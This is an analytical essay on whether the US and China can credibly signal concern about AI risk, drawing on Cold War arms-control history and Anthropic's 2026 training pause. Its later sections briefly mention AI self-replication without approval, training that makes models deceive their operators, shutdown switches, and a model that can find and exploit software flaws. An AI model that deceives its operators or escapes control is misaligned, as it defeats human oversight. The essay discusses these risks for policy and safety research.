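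In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026), Crozier also traced the backing of groups that warn about AI itself to allies of Anthropic. Those connections may be a reason to doubt the groups' independence. But Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips out of China, so it would be odd for Beijing to use a group that served Anthropic's interests.

The posts from the operations that OpenAI and X described were about electricity prices, tariffs and stolen data. None warned that AI might escape human control. The operations are evidence that some people in China wanted to exploit American discontent with AI companies, but not that China was behind the safety warnings.

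### Serving China without knowing it

The most defensible form of the accusation is that China would gain if American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, even if the Americans calling for restraint were sincere and no money or bots were involved. China also has a motive to encourage those calls, and some of its operators have tried to sway the debate. OpenAI compares these operations with earlier Chinese campaigns against rare-earth companies, in Texas and elsewhere, that threatened China's hold on the market. The operators' methods may improve, and investigators could already have missed a more skillful campaign.

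But helping a rival by accident is different from working for it, as it was for the Americans who supported a nuclear freeze in the 1980s. Critics who worry about accidental help can ask what a proposal requires of China. A call for American companies to stop regardless of what China does is much more open to this objection than a call for both countries to slow down, with checks.

The Chinese reaction to Amodei's essay is also evidence against the idea that restraint is a Chinese plan. A government that wanted American companies to slow down could have praised the essay's call for them to do so, but the Foreign Ministry and the Global Times criticized the essay.

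The public attacks on the proposal are some evidence that Beijing is not secretly promoting American restraint, though it remains possible that it is. A skeptic can reply that Chinese praise would have ruined the proposal in Washington, so a clever government would attack it in public and help it in secret. Beijing might also want the Americans to slow down without doing so itself. But suppose the skeptic starts with a 20 percent estimate that Beijing is secretly promoting American restraint. If a government doing so would attack the essay half the time, and a government with no such plan would attack it 80 percent of the time, the attacks should lower that estimate to about 14 percent.

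The accusation can make the debate less informative. *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents* (Klippenstein, 2026) reports a September 2026 Justice Department warning that people who further a foreign power's "goals" in public, including at demonstrations, must notify the government or risk prosecution. An American who sincerely wants AI to slow down may worry that a prosecutor would call this a Chinese goal. If such people stay quiet, officials will hear fewer warnings and may conclude from the silence that there is little to fear.

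## What makes a rival's warning believable?

Americans and Chinese can easily dismiss each other's safety appeals, because making an appeal requires so little sacrifice. A government is more persuasive when it gives something up. Doing so can serve as a costly signal, which is an act that a sincere party would take but an insincere one would consider too great a sacrifice.

Suppose a state gives up 4 units of value by pausing its AI program, and its rival will respond by pausing too. A sincere state, which fears the danger, values this joint restraint at 6 units. An opportunist, which would rather race, values it at only 3. The sincere state gains 2 units by pausing, while the opportunist would lose 1, so a rival that sees a pause can conclude that the state is sincere.

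But an opportunist that plans to keep working in secret while its rival holds back may value the rival's restraint at 8. Then both kinds of state pause, and the rival can't tell which kind it faces. A longer pause doesn't help, because only a loss greater than 8 would deter the opportunist, and a sincere state won't accept a loss greater than 6.

To be believed, the sincere state needs to do something that would hurt an opportunist more if it did the same. Opening its laboratories to inspection might set a sincere state back by 1 unit, in lost time and a few commercial secrets, and an opportunist by 9, because inspectors would find the hidden work.

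| Act | Opportunist's value for the response | Sincere state's net gain | Opportunist's net gain | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 3 − 4 = −1 | Only the sincere state |
| Pause | 8 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 8 − 4 = 4 | Both |
| Inspection | 8 | 6 − 1 = 5 | 8 − 9 = −1 | Only the sincere state |

### Kydd's theory of reassurance

In these examples the rival always responds, but a real state has to act without knowing whether its rival will. The political scientist Andrew Kydd built his theory around this risk. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), he concluded that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

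Suppose there is only a 50 percent chance that the rival will respond. The response is then worth 3 on average to the sincere state and 1.5 to the opportunist that values it at 3, so neither will accept a loss of 4 to pause. A smaller step that means a loss of 2 would still distinguish them, if it had the same chance of winning the same response. With a 10 percent chance, the loss would have to be between 0.3 and 0.6. The opening step should therefore be small when distrust is deep. If the opportunist values the response at 8, no step that imposes the same loss on both states will distinguish them.

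Scholars disagree about how often states can find a suitable step. Offensive realists, as Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe them, think states must assume the worst about each other, so even harmless states end up competing. Others argue that a harmless state should always be able to find a signal that gives up enough to be believed without risking too much. Judging by the numbers above, "always" seems too strong, because whether such a signal exists depends on what a cheat would gain.

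Sacrifices can build trust in a way that repeated warnings can't. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a rival is sincere, and that a sincere state would make a certain sacrifice 60 percent of the time and an opportunist 10 percent of the time. After one such sacrifice, the listener's trust rises to 40 percent, and after a second, independent one, to 80 percent. In the earlier example, where the listener thought the danger 20 percent likely, a warning raised that estimate to only 21 percent when trust was 10 percent. The same warning would raise it to 27 percent at 40 percent trust and to 45 percent at 80 percent trust.

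The estimate is well below certainty because sincere people make mistakes. A state that accepts large losses to restrain itself has given good evidence that it is afraid, but what it fears may be harmless.

### Osgood's small steps

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for rivals who hardly trusted each other to begin reducing tension. He advised the United States to take a series of small conciliatory steps on its own. It would announce each step beforehand as part of this policy, invite the Soviet Union to respond in a way of its choosing, and carry out the step on schedule whatever Moscow said. The steps should be easy to check, and none should weaken the American ability to retaliate against an attack. If the Soviets responded, the next steps could be bigger. If they took advantage, the United States would resist and then return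 to conciliation.

Anyone who accepts the deterrence model will object that Moscow would accept each step, give nothing in return, and wait for the next. Kydd's theory suggests a different problem. A step that leaves a country's security intact may require so little sacrifice that an opportunist would take it too. Osgood partly answers this by insisting that the steps continue even when the rival doesn't return them, since a long series of unreturned steps requires more sacrifice than one gesture. The psychologist Svenn Lindskold reviewed laboratory research on Osgood's plan in 1978 and found broad support for it, but the participants were playing games for small sums, with far less at stake than a country defending itself.

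The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought President Kennedy had tried something similar in 1963. On June 10, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The Soviet press printed his speech, and the two governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty within two months. However, Kennedy gave up little, because the Americans had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the year before. Khrushchev also had his own reasons to want a treaty, including his quarrel with China, so the episode is weak evidence that the gesture persuaded him.

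### Gorbachev stops testing

Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 halt to nuclear testing is a harder case for the theory. He became Soviet leader that March, and in the summer he announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from August 6, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He invited the United States to join. The Reagan administration called this propaganda, saying the Soviets had hurried through a round of tests beforehand and could easily go a few months without more. Instead, it invited Soviet experts to measure an American test in Nevada.

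The American objection was reasonable in August 1985. The moratorium was due to last only until the end of the year, and a government that had just finished its tests would lose little by pausing. The Soviet Union also stood to gain a great deal if the United States joined, because the Americans wanted tests for new weapons and for Reagan's planned missile defense. Even a Soviet leader who cared nothing about the arms race would have wanted to stop that work. This was close to the case in which the opportunist values the response at 8 and a pause is uninformative.

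The objection weakened as the months passed. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times, to more than 18 months in all, while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. He also let American scientists set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. By the time the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it had given up far more by not testing than Washington had first assumed, but the administration had not changed its position. It did not want a test ban on any terms then available, so it had little reason to look for evidence that the Soviet offer was sincere.

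Costly signals can also get lost among other news. In *Getting Your Message Across*, Bowen (2021) studies both failed and successful signals during the Cold War, and writes that policymakers must judge a rival from an overwhelming amount of often conflicting information. In 1985 and 1986, American policymakers had to weigh the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests against the Soviet war in Afghanistan.

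### Missiles, inspectors and tanks

In December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of about 300 to 3,400 miles. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed more than 2,600 missiles, and the Soviet Union had destroyed more than twice as many as the United States, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media.

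Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that in February 1987 Moscow stopped insisting that a deal on these missiles wait for agreement on long-range weapons and missile defense. It then agreed to give up its new SS-23 missile, although Soviet officials said the missile's range was too short for the treaty to cover. Gorbachev also had a practical motive. He was pressing the Americans to halve long-range nuclear weapons before Reagan left office, and concessions on shorter-range missiles might have made that more likely.

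The inspections were probably more revealing than the number of missiles. Khrushchev had kept inspectors out partly because they would have seen how weak his country was. Gorbachev now let Americans watch the destruction of missiles, visit bases at short notice and station themselves outside a missile factory at Votkinsk for up to 13 years. A government planning to hide missiles would have had much more to lose from this than an honest one.

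But an honest government can also have reasons to refuse inspection. American negotiators had long demanded the right to search suspicious sites almost anywhere. When the Soviets became willing to accept very intrusive inspection in 1987, the Americans withdrew the demand, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same access to American intelligence sites and defense companies. A Soviet observer who took this as proof of cheating would have been wrong. Refusing inspectors is therefore weaker evidence of bad faith than inviting them is of good faith.

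Historians disagree about how much personal trust mattered. In *The INF Treaty in Perspective*, Greiner argues that the missiles would have stayed in Europe if Reagan and Gorbachev had not come to trust each other. In *Trust or verification?*, Wheeler, Baker and Considine treat accepting vulnerability as part of how the two sides made the treaty, even though it provided for inspections. The two accounts are compatible if a leader needs some trust to let inspectors in, and their findings then give him reason to trust more.

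On December 7, 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 men within two years, without asking for anything in return. It would withdraw 50,000 men and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and disband six tank divisions stationed there.

This cut was smaller than the one Dulles had attributed to economic need in 1956, but it was a better signal because it removed some forward tank divisions. An army that meant only to defend itself could spare them, but they were what an army preparing a surprise attack on Western Europe would have needed most.

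### Which acts changed American minds?

Reagan changed his mind before the troop cuts. When a reporter in Moscow asked him in May 1988 whether he still thought the Soviet Union was an "evil empire", he said he had been talking about another time, another era. By then he had signed the INF Treaty, and Soviet troops had begun to leave Afghanistan. He had also met Gorbachev four times and liked him, so we can't tell from his answer which of these had persuaded him.

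The troop cuts surprised American intelligence. Douglas MacEachin, who led the CIA's analysis of the Soviet Union, told senators that same month that if his office had predicted such a cut a week earlier, people would have said it was crazy. Analysts should change their opinion of an adversary more after an act they did not expect than after one they did.

Even so, some officials remained suspicious. In January 1989, President Bush's new national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said the Cold War was not over and that Gorbachev might be trying to make trouble within the Western alliance. The Bush administration spent months reviewing its policy. Its doubts faded mainly after the Soviet Union let communist governments in Eastern Europe fall later that year. Kydd argued that Gorbachev reassured Americans only by making sacrifices such as withdrawing from Afghanistan and Eastern Europe. The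 order of events supports his argument, but these acts came so close together that nobody can measure the effect of each.

Other scholars attribute the same events to Soviet weakness. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in 2001 that economic decline left Moscow with little choice but to retreat. If they are right, the cuts were a poor signal of intentions, because cutting an army that a country can't afford may save it money, and even an aggressive state would make such cuts if it were bankrupt. Americans who had favored pressure could also say, as Dulles had, that the concessions showed pressure was working.

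Soviet weakness explains why Gorbachev wanted a smaller army, but it less easily explains why he began the cuts with the forces best suited to attack, or why he admitted American inspectors, which saved no money. The dispute over his motives also mattered less to NATO's safety than to historians, because Soviet tanks that had left East Germany could not take part in a surprise attack, whatever his reasons for moving them. A sacrifice that also reduces a country's ability to do harm makes a suspicious rival safer, even if the rival draws no conclusion about motives.

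### Six weeks at Anthropic

The nearest recent case in AI is Anthropic's decision to delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which Amodei announced on November 30, 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic wanted the time to protect its model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well the model's behavior matches its developers' intentions. It also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work.

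If Anthropic really lost six weeks, it gave up between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead over China. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, thinks the effect was far smaller. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports the group's median estimate that the delay set back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, so it still made much of the progress it would have made otherwise.

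Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Lifland expects this wait to matter more than the six weeks if the company keeps to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research. It would then delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers could carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

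These estimates measure how much safer the delay makes the world, not how much Anthropic gave up for it. A company could lose a great deal of revenue by releasing its best model six weeks late, even if the delay postponed dangerous AI by only three days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour near a cliff in fog. That is a reason to think the wait is inadequate, but it could still be sincere.

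The cost to Anthropic is also uncertain. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news, so investors apparently did not expect the delay to do much harm, though share prices move for many reasons. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training other models and would have paused anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. That is plausible at a company where employees have publicly resigned over safety, but an inspection would be a stronger check.

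Suppose a Chinese analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Anthropic is sincere. He expects a sincere company to announce such a delay 50 percent of the time, and an insincere one, hoping for good publicity, to do so 30 percent of the time. The announcement should raise his estimate to about 63 percent. It would raise it much more if outsiders could confirm what the company had given up. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made this point about earlier slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

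Anthropic has opened itself to some scrutiny by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Evaluators with an employee's access could see whether staff used a new model too early, a check that would place little burden on an honest company. But 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic主动给AI踩刹车* (2026) reports that when the testing organization METR studied how much Anthropic's AI had sped up the company's own work, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered important, on the grounds that it was commercially sensitive.

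### How the Chinese press took it

The early Chinese coverage was much calmer than the attacks on Amodei's September essay. In *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), the technology site ifanr (爱范儿) called the delay clearly costly, coming less than two weeks after Anthropic had sold shares to the public. It also reported criticism that Amodei's public positions contradicted some of his company's lobbying. A short report in the business outlet Yicai, *Anthropic将下一代AI模型预训练推迟至明年1月* (樊, 2026), noted that the decision came as Democrats were regaining control of Congress. Amodei was asking Congress for legislation, so he had a reason to impress Washington whether or not he had Beijing in mind.

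Neither report mentions the export controls that had angered Chinese critics in September, or any response from the Chinese government. Technology and business reporters have different interests from the Global Times, so their tone doesn't show that anyone in Beijing now trusts Anthropic more.

Chinese critics looking for a plan to hold their country back could still find one. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the essay announcing the delay also supported three bills in Congress, the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, as ways of restraining China. The delay itself was partly meant to protect Anthropic's model from theft, including by Chinese companies. It is evidence that Amodei fears AI, but it is little evidence of whether he would let China catch up, because someone who feared both AI and China could make the same decision as someone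 who feared only AI.

### Can a company signal for a country?

Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that Anthropic had earlier cited agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for a worldwide AI pause. But the people who made the concessions in 1987 commanded the missiles, whereas Amodei can't commit OpenAI or Google to a pause, let alone the American government. If Anthropic slows down and its American rivals don't, the United States keeps its lead and Beijing has received no concession. A report summarized by a center at Fudan University in Shanghai similarly argues that a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind its competitors without achieving its safety aims, so the pause should cover leading laboratories in several countries and include effective checks.

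A company's actions can reveal what the people closest to the technology believe. A Chinese official who suspects that warnings about losing control of AI are made up has some reason to reconsider when American companies spend money because they fear it. According to 爱范儿, OpenAI said it had paused the training and testing of its most powerful models in September and that this had hurt its competitive position. If every leading American company paused at the same time, and outsiders could confirm it, the American lead would shrink even if the White House had opposed the pause. China could respond to such a pause without deciding what Washington intended.

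The American government would have to act itself to show that it wanted restraint. Lifland's group wants it to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. An American government that only wanted to stay ahead would hardly pause first, so this would be a much stronger signal than six weeks at one company. It would also use up part of the American lead. Osgood would have the government pause for one month, announce the start and end dates beforehand, let outsiders check the pause, and extend it if China responded. A cautious president could accept that risk, although one month might look like a publicity stunt.

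### What could China do?

A Chinese company could copy Anthropic by delaying its next large model, but Americans would probably explain the delay as they explained Soviet troop cuts. Chinese developers are short of advanced chips, which could also delay a model. An order from the Chinese government would be more informative, especially if it held back a finished model that was expected to sell well and cited the risk of losing control. Foreigners would also have more reason to treat the decision as official policy, because the Chinese government has more power over its companies than Washington has over Anthropic.

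China could instead let foreign evaluators test models before their release. Several Chinese companies already publish their models for anybody to download, so testing those models would reveal little new. Opening up unreleased models and the computing centers that train them would reveal more. A government with a secret program would have much to lose from such access, but an honest one might also refuse it to protect military secrets, as the Americans did in 1987.

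The Chinese government could also make its warnings more believable by publishing a detailed account of a serious failure in one of its own laboratories. The account would embarrass the government, which presents its AI as well controlled, and would give American companies an argument for their own products. A government that was raising alarms only to slow the Americans down would prefer to publicize an American failure.

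If Chinese companies stopped distilling American models, they would lose a useful shortcut that a China bent on overtaking the United States would be reluctant to give up. Stopping would be better evidence that China is willing to accept limits than that it fears AI. The practical advantage of this step over the others is that American companies could look for the change in their own records without sending anyone to China, although middlemen who resell access would make some of the copying hard to trace.

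## Can scientists from rival countries narrow the disagreement?

Scientists from rival countries can study whether a danger is real, which a government's sacrifices can't show. A Soviet physicist who distrusted Washington could still check an American physicist's calculation. If the scientists agree on an estimate and each group persuades its own government, the two governments will disagree less about the danger, even if they trust each other no more than before.

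### How expert agreement reaches governments

Political scientists call a group that can narrow a disagreement between rival countries an epistemic community. In his *Introduction* (1992) to a journal issue on the idea, Peter Haas defined it as a network of professionals with recognized expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. Between rivals, the shared standards probably matter most, because they let an expert from one country admit that an expert from the other was right.

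In Haas's account, the process starts when leaders don't understand a problem well enough to know their own interests. They ask experts, who explain what is happening and what each policy would do. Some experts then take posts in ministries and international bodies, where their view becomes routine. If this happens in two countries at once, their policies may converge.

Leaders often don't notice how little they understand, so Haas thought it often takes a crisis or shock to make them seek expert advice. Some scholars expect leaders to defer to anyone who offers credible technical advice, while others expect them to accept only advice that helps them get what they already wanted. Haas added that when the evidence is ambiguous and the experts are divided, leaders tend to decide on political grounds.

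Cross found in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (2013) that most later research had focused narrowly on groups of scientists and on single cases. That leaves little basis for estimating how often such groups succeed.

### The argument against missile defense

In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union were both developing anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which are meant to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Many American scientists came to think that these defenses would be ineffective and dangerous. A rival could overwhelm them by building more warheads, which would speed up the arms race. The defenses could also make a crisis more dangerous by giving an advantage to whichever side fired first.

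Suppose a country's defense can stop 100 missiles and its rival has 500. If the rival fires them all, 400 get through. But if the country strikes first and destroys 400 on the ground, its defense can stop the remaining 100. Without the defense, the same strike would leave the rival with 100 missiles to fire back, a strong reason not to attack.

American scientists put this case to Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash Conferences, a series of meetings on nuclear dangers that began in 1957, and in smaller talks that grew out of them. In *Arms Control Physics*, the physicist Frank von Hippel credits talks in 1964 with persuading two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, who then helped persuade their government.

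The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was still resisting in 1967. In London that February, he attacked the American argument that offensive missiles were cheaper than defenses, asking British ministers what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way", according to the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967).

In June, Kosygin met President Lyndon Johnson in Glassboro, New Jersey. Over lunch, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara urged Kosygin to accept limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. Kosygin answered as though McNamara wanted to limit only defenses, and said he would agree if the Americans considered the whole arms race. McNamara repeated that he meant both. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* records that Kosygin said that afternoon he was still shocked by a speech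 in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that two days later he again objected that the Americans wanted to discuss only defensive systems. He also saw little hope for arms talks while the Vietnam War continued.

Kosygin objected to a halt to defenses even though he had told the British that he fully understood how one side's defenses could lead the other to build more offensive weapons. He expected money saved on defenses to go into offensive missiles, and he said the United States was doing less work on defenses than the Soviet Union. A halt to defenses alone would therefore have required Moscow to give up more, so he had reason to suspect the proposal even if the reasoning behind it was sound.

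The setting may not have helped. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, said privately that August that McNamara should have made his case to Kosygin alone instead of in front of so many people. He added that diplomats struggled in these debates because opponents of an agreement could raise technical points that a diplomat, unlike a scientist, couldn't answer.

### Did ideas or costs change Soviet minds?

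In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each of them to two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a missile base. They cut this to one area each in 1974.

In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) traces the treaty to an American epistemic community. No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so leaders had to rely on abstract models of how one might start. American experts developed the models, the American government used them as a basis for negotiation, and the ideas spread to the Soviet Union. In this account, Soviet experts came to accept an American idea, rather than pooling evidence with the Americans to reach a joint estimate.

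In *Unarmed Forces*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives more of the credit to contacts between scientists. Rani, who tested his argument in a case study for the Effective Altruism Forum, found strong evidence that the meetings changed some Soviet scientists' minds. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply skeptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after informal meetings with Americans. Two of the Americans who met him both before and after the change thought those meetings had caused it.

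Soviet scientists could have read the argument in American journals, but those journals discussed American interests. In person, Americans could explain why limits would serve the Soviet Union too, and answer objections over several meetings. The Soviet scientists also came to know the Americans well enough to believe they were sincere.

The evidence that these scientists then changed their leaders' minds is weaker. They had access to the leaders, but almost no record survives of what they said. Soviet leaders did start using the argument about stability, but perhaps only because Americans talked in those terms.

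Rani thinks another explanation is about equally likely. Leonid Brezhnev wanted an arms control success, and by the time negotiations began, Soviet leaders may have concluded from failed projects that no missile defense would work. If so, the treaty let the Soviet Union trade away something it had already given up on. Records of what Soviet engineers were promising in the late 1960s could help settle the dispute. If the engineers still expected a working defense and the leaders gave it up anyway, concerns about stability probably mattered.

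The two explanations overlap. American scientists had argued that missile defenses were both futile and destabilizing, so a Soviet leader who gave them up as a waste of money had accepted half of that argument, wherever he heard it. In both accounts, the leaders also had other reasons to want an agreement, which fits the view that governments take the advice that suits them. The treaty's direct effect on the arms race was probably small, since the Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972.

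### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In March 1983, President Reagan called for a new missile defense program, which critics nicknamed Star Wars. A group of Soviet scientists led by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov wrote to their American colleagues, reminding them that Americans had once persuaded senior Soviet physicists that such defenses were futile, and asked whether the Americans had changed their minds. In *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*, von Hippel (2013) recalls that the Federation of American Scientists, which he then chaired, replied that it had not. He and his colleagues went to Moscow that November.

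These contacts became useful when Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests in 1985 and the Reagan administration said that nobody could verify a moratorium. Seismic instruments were already quite sensitive. In 1979, during an earthquake elsewhere, an array in Norway had detected a half-kiloton chemical explosion about 4,000 kilometers away at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, the main Soviet test site.

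Thomas Cochran, a physicist at an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), wanted to go further and put instruments near both countries' test sites. He got the idea from a Livermore weapons laboratory paper about muffling underground explosions. The Soviet foreign ministry turned him down, so he approached the Soviet Academy of Sciences, where Velikhov was a vice president. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, the NRDC and the Academy agreed to set up stations around the main Soviet and American test sites.

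Within two months, American seismologists had brought 20 tons of equipment to Kazakhstan and were recording about 100 kilometers from the Soviet test site. The speed mattered because, when Velikhov described the project to the Politburo, many members disliked it and Gorbachev wondered whether it should go ahead. Velikhov later told von Hippel that he had apologized and replied that the Americans were already there.

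The Americans set up three stations and later lowered permanent instruments into holes 100 meters deep. For the first seven months they had no Soviet nuclear explosion to record, because the Soviet Union held no tests until February 1987, but their data were still useful for designing a network that could monitor a test ban from inside the country. In 1987, the Soviets set off 20 tons of chemical explosive at the test site to show how sensitive the instruments were. Cochran recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025) that they repeated the demonstration in Nevada the next year.

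The explosion was only a fiftieth of a kiloton. A monitor must be sensitive to small signals to detect muffled tests. But everyone knew when and where the explosion would take place, so catching a test that a government was trying to hide would have been harder.

### What the stations changed

Von Hippel thinks the project probably had a bigger political impact than the moratorium itself, because it showed, before Moscow agreed to inspections under the INF Treaty, that the Soviets would accept monitoring inside their borders. He helped arrange the project, so he isn't a neutral judge. But Congress did respond. Cochran says several moderate Democrats came to support a moratorium after hearing about the work in Kazakhstan. The House passed a resolution calling for a one-year joint halt if the Soviets accepted on-site inspections.

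The Reagan and first Bush administrations opposed a ban for six more years. Congress attached limits on testing to a spending bill in 1992, and President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, so the stations probably don't deserve most of the credit. They did make it harder to argue that verification was impossible, which mattered more to members of Congress who had doubted that a ban could be verified than to an administration that wanted to keep testing anyway.

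At the stations in Kazakhstan, American and Soviet scientists studied whether one country could tell that the other was keeping a promise. In their earlier talks on missile defense, they had argued instead over how dangerous the defenses were.

Velikhov arranged other visits that tested American claims about Soviet weapons. The Pentagon had published an artist's picture of what it said was a laser missile defense installation at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. In 1989, an American delegation found lasers there that were far weaker than one the United States was already testing. One American weapons expert who saw the delegation's pictures exclaimed, "Toys!" But a visit could also confirm an accusation. In 1987, Americans visited a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, whose location in the middle of Siberia violated the ABM Treaty. A year later, the Soviet government offered to dismantle it.

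### Chinese and Western scientists on AI

AI scientists have tried something similar. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior researchers from China and the West. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. Their joint statement shows that researchers from rival countries can agree on what would be dangerous. It is weaker evidence of what most researchers in those countries think, because scientists who are already worried have more reason to attend.

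In the International AI Safety Report, more than 100 experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio summarize the research on what advanced AI can do and what might go wrong. A Chinese official can cite it without relying on the word of an American company or the American government.

Chinese experts do use the report. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent foreign policy think tank, cited it in May 2026 to argue that managing AI risks had become a global issue, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The think tank also warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026) drew on the report's findings about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Xiao, who is at Tsinghua University, later criticized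 Amodei's plan to slow AI.

Xiao has also taken part in Track II dialogues, which are talks between experts from rival countries who do not formally represent their governments. She writes that many participants have similar concerns, and that they discuss subjects from loss of control to the meaning of technical terms. This is compatible with the different priorities that Geopolitechs described, because people can share a fear of the distant future and still disagree about what to discuss now.

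Singer and colleagues describe how such contacts reached the Chinese state. A small group of Chinese scientists began to worry about advanced AI in the late 2010s. The subject became more respectable in China when prominent Chinese figures attended the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain and signed that year's statement on extinction. Some of them helped found China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes in 2025. They included Andrew Yao, the country's only Turing Award winner, and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's State Council. Concern about AI spread from one country's experts to another's and changed to suit local politics, much as ideas did in Adler's account of arms control.

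This is weaker evidence that the experts have changed what the government does. Singer and colleagues think Beijing backed the new body mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions. As of June 2025, the body did not appear to be set up to test advanced models, although some of its member institutions tested them.

### Why it is harder to test AI together

Some American experts in Track II talks have suggested the two countries could cooperate on safety tests without sharing their core models. They mention checks on whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon, and rules for what an AI agent may do without permission. Others would go further and build a shutdown switch into every frontier system.

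A thorough test can expose the technology it examines. A seismometer 100 kilometers from an explosion can show roughly how large the explosion was, but little about how to build the bomb. To examine an AI system thoroughly, outsiders may need its training data, its code and its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone who copies the weights has the system. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts worry that joint evaluations could become a way to collect intelligence on Chinese AI companies and sensitive government data. Many would regard deep inspection as unacceptable. But if outsiders can only send a model questions and read its answers, the developer may be able to hide a great deal.

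American companies would have similar worries. A model that is good at finding security flaws could help Chinese testers find flaws in American computers. The tests are sensitive too, since a good test of whether AI can do a dangerous task may show people how to get it to do that task.

Rival countries may also disagree about who decides what counts as dangerous. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on testing methods and reporting accidents, but says China wouldn't accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States alone had defined. Kosygin might have shared this concern, since he heard the case against missile defense from the Americans.

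Scientists need much less access to study a danger than to check whether a rival is keeping a promise. Suppose Americans find that a certain way of training models makes them deceive their operators. If they publish the method, Chinese researchers can try it on their own models instead of taking the Americans' word for it. This could bring the two countries' estimates of the danger closer together, though it wouldn't reveal whether either had a more dangerous model hidden. This approach works only when the experiment is safe to publish.

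### Did one AI model move both governments?

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos model because it was so good at finding software flaws, many of them still unfixed. Reports suggested that it could also turn those flaws into working attacks. Geopolitechs suggested that Mythos might shock governments into acting on AI after years of debate, as the Chernobyl accident did for nuclear safety.

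The timing supports this. Washington and Beijing had held no formal talks on AI risks for two years, even though experts from both countries kept meeting. On April 24, an American Treasury official said AI would be on the agenda of the May summit in Beijing, which produced the new dialogue. Washington's focus on nonstate actors is also consistent with this, since such actors might misuse a model like Mythos. In China, the think tank that cited the International AI Safety Report also pointed to Mythos.

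But some of the movement came earlier. A Chinese scholar, Zhao Hai, called for renewed government talks on AI in January, and Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks in February. The summit also gave both governments a reason to announce something. Another explanation, from Geopolitechs, is that requiring safety reviews for the most capable American models would slow American companies down, so Washington would want China to adopt similar reviews.

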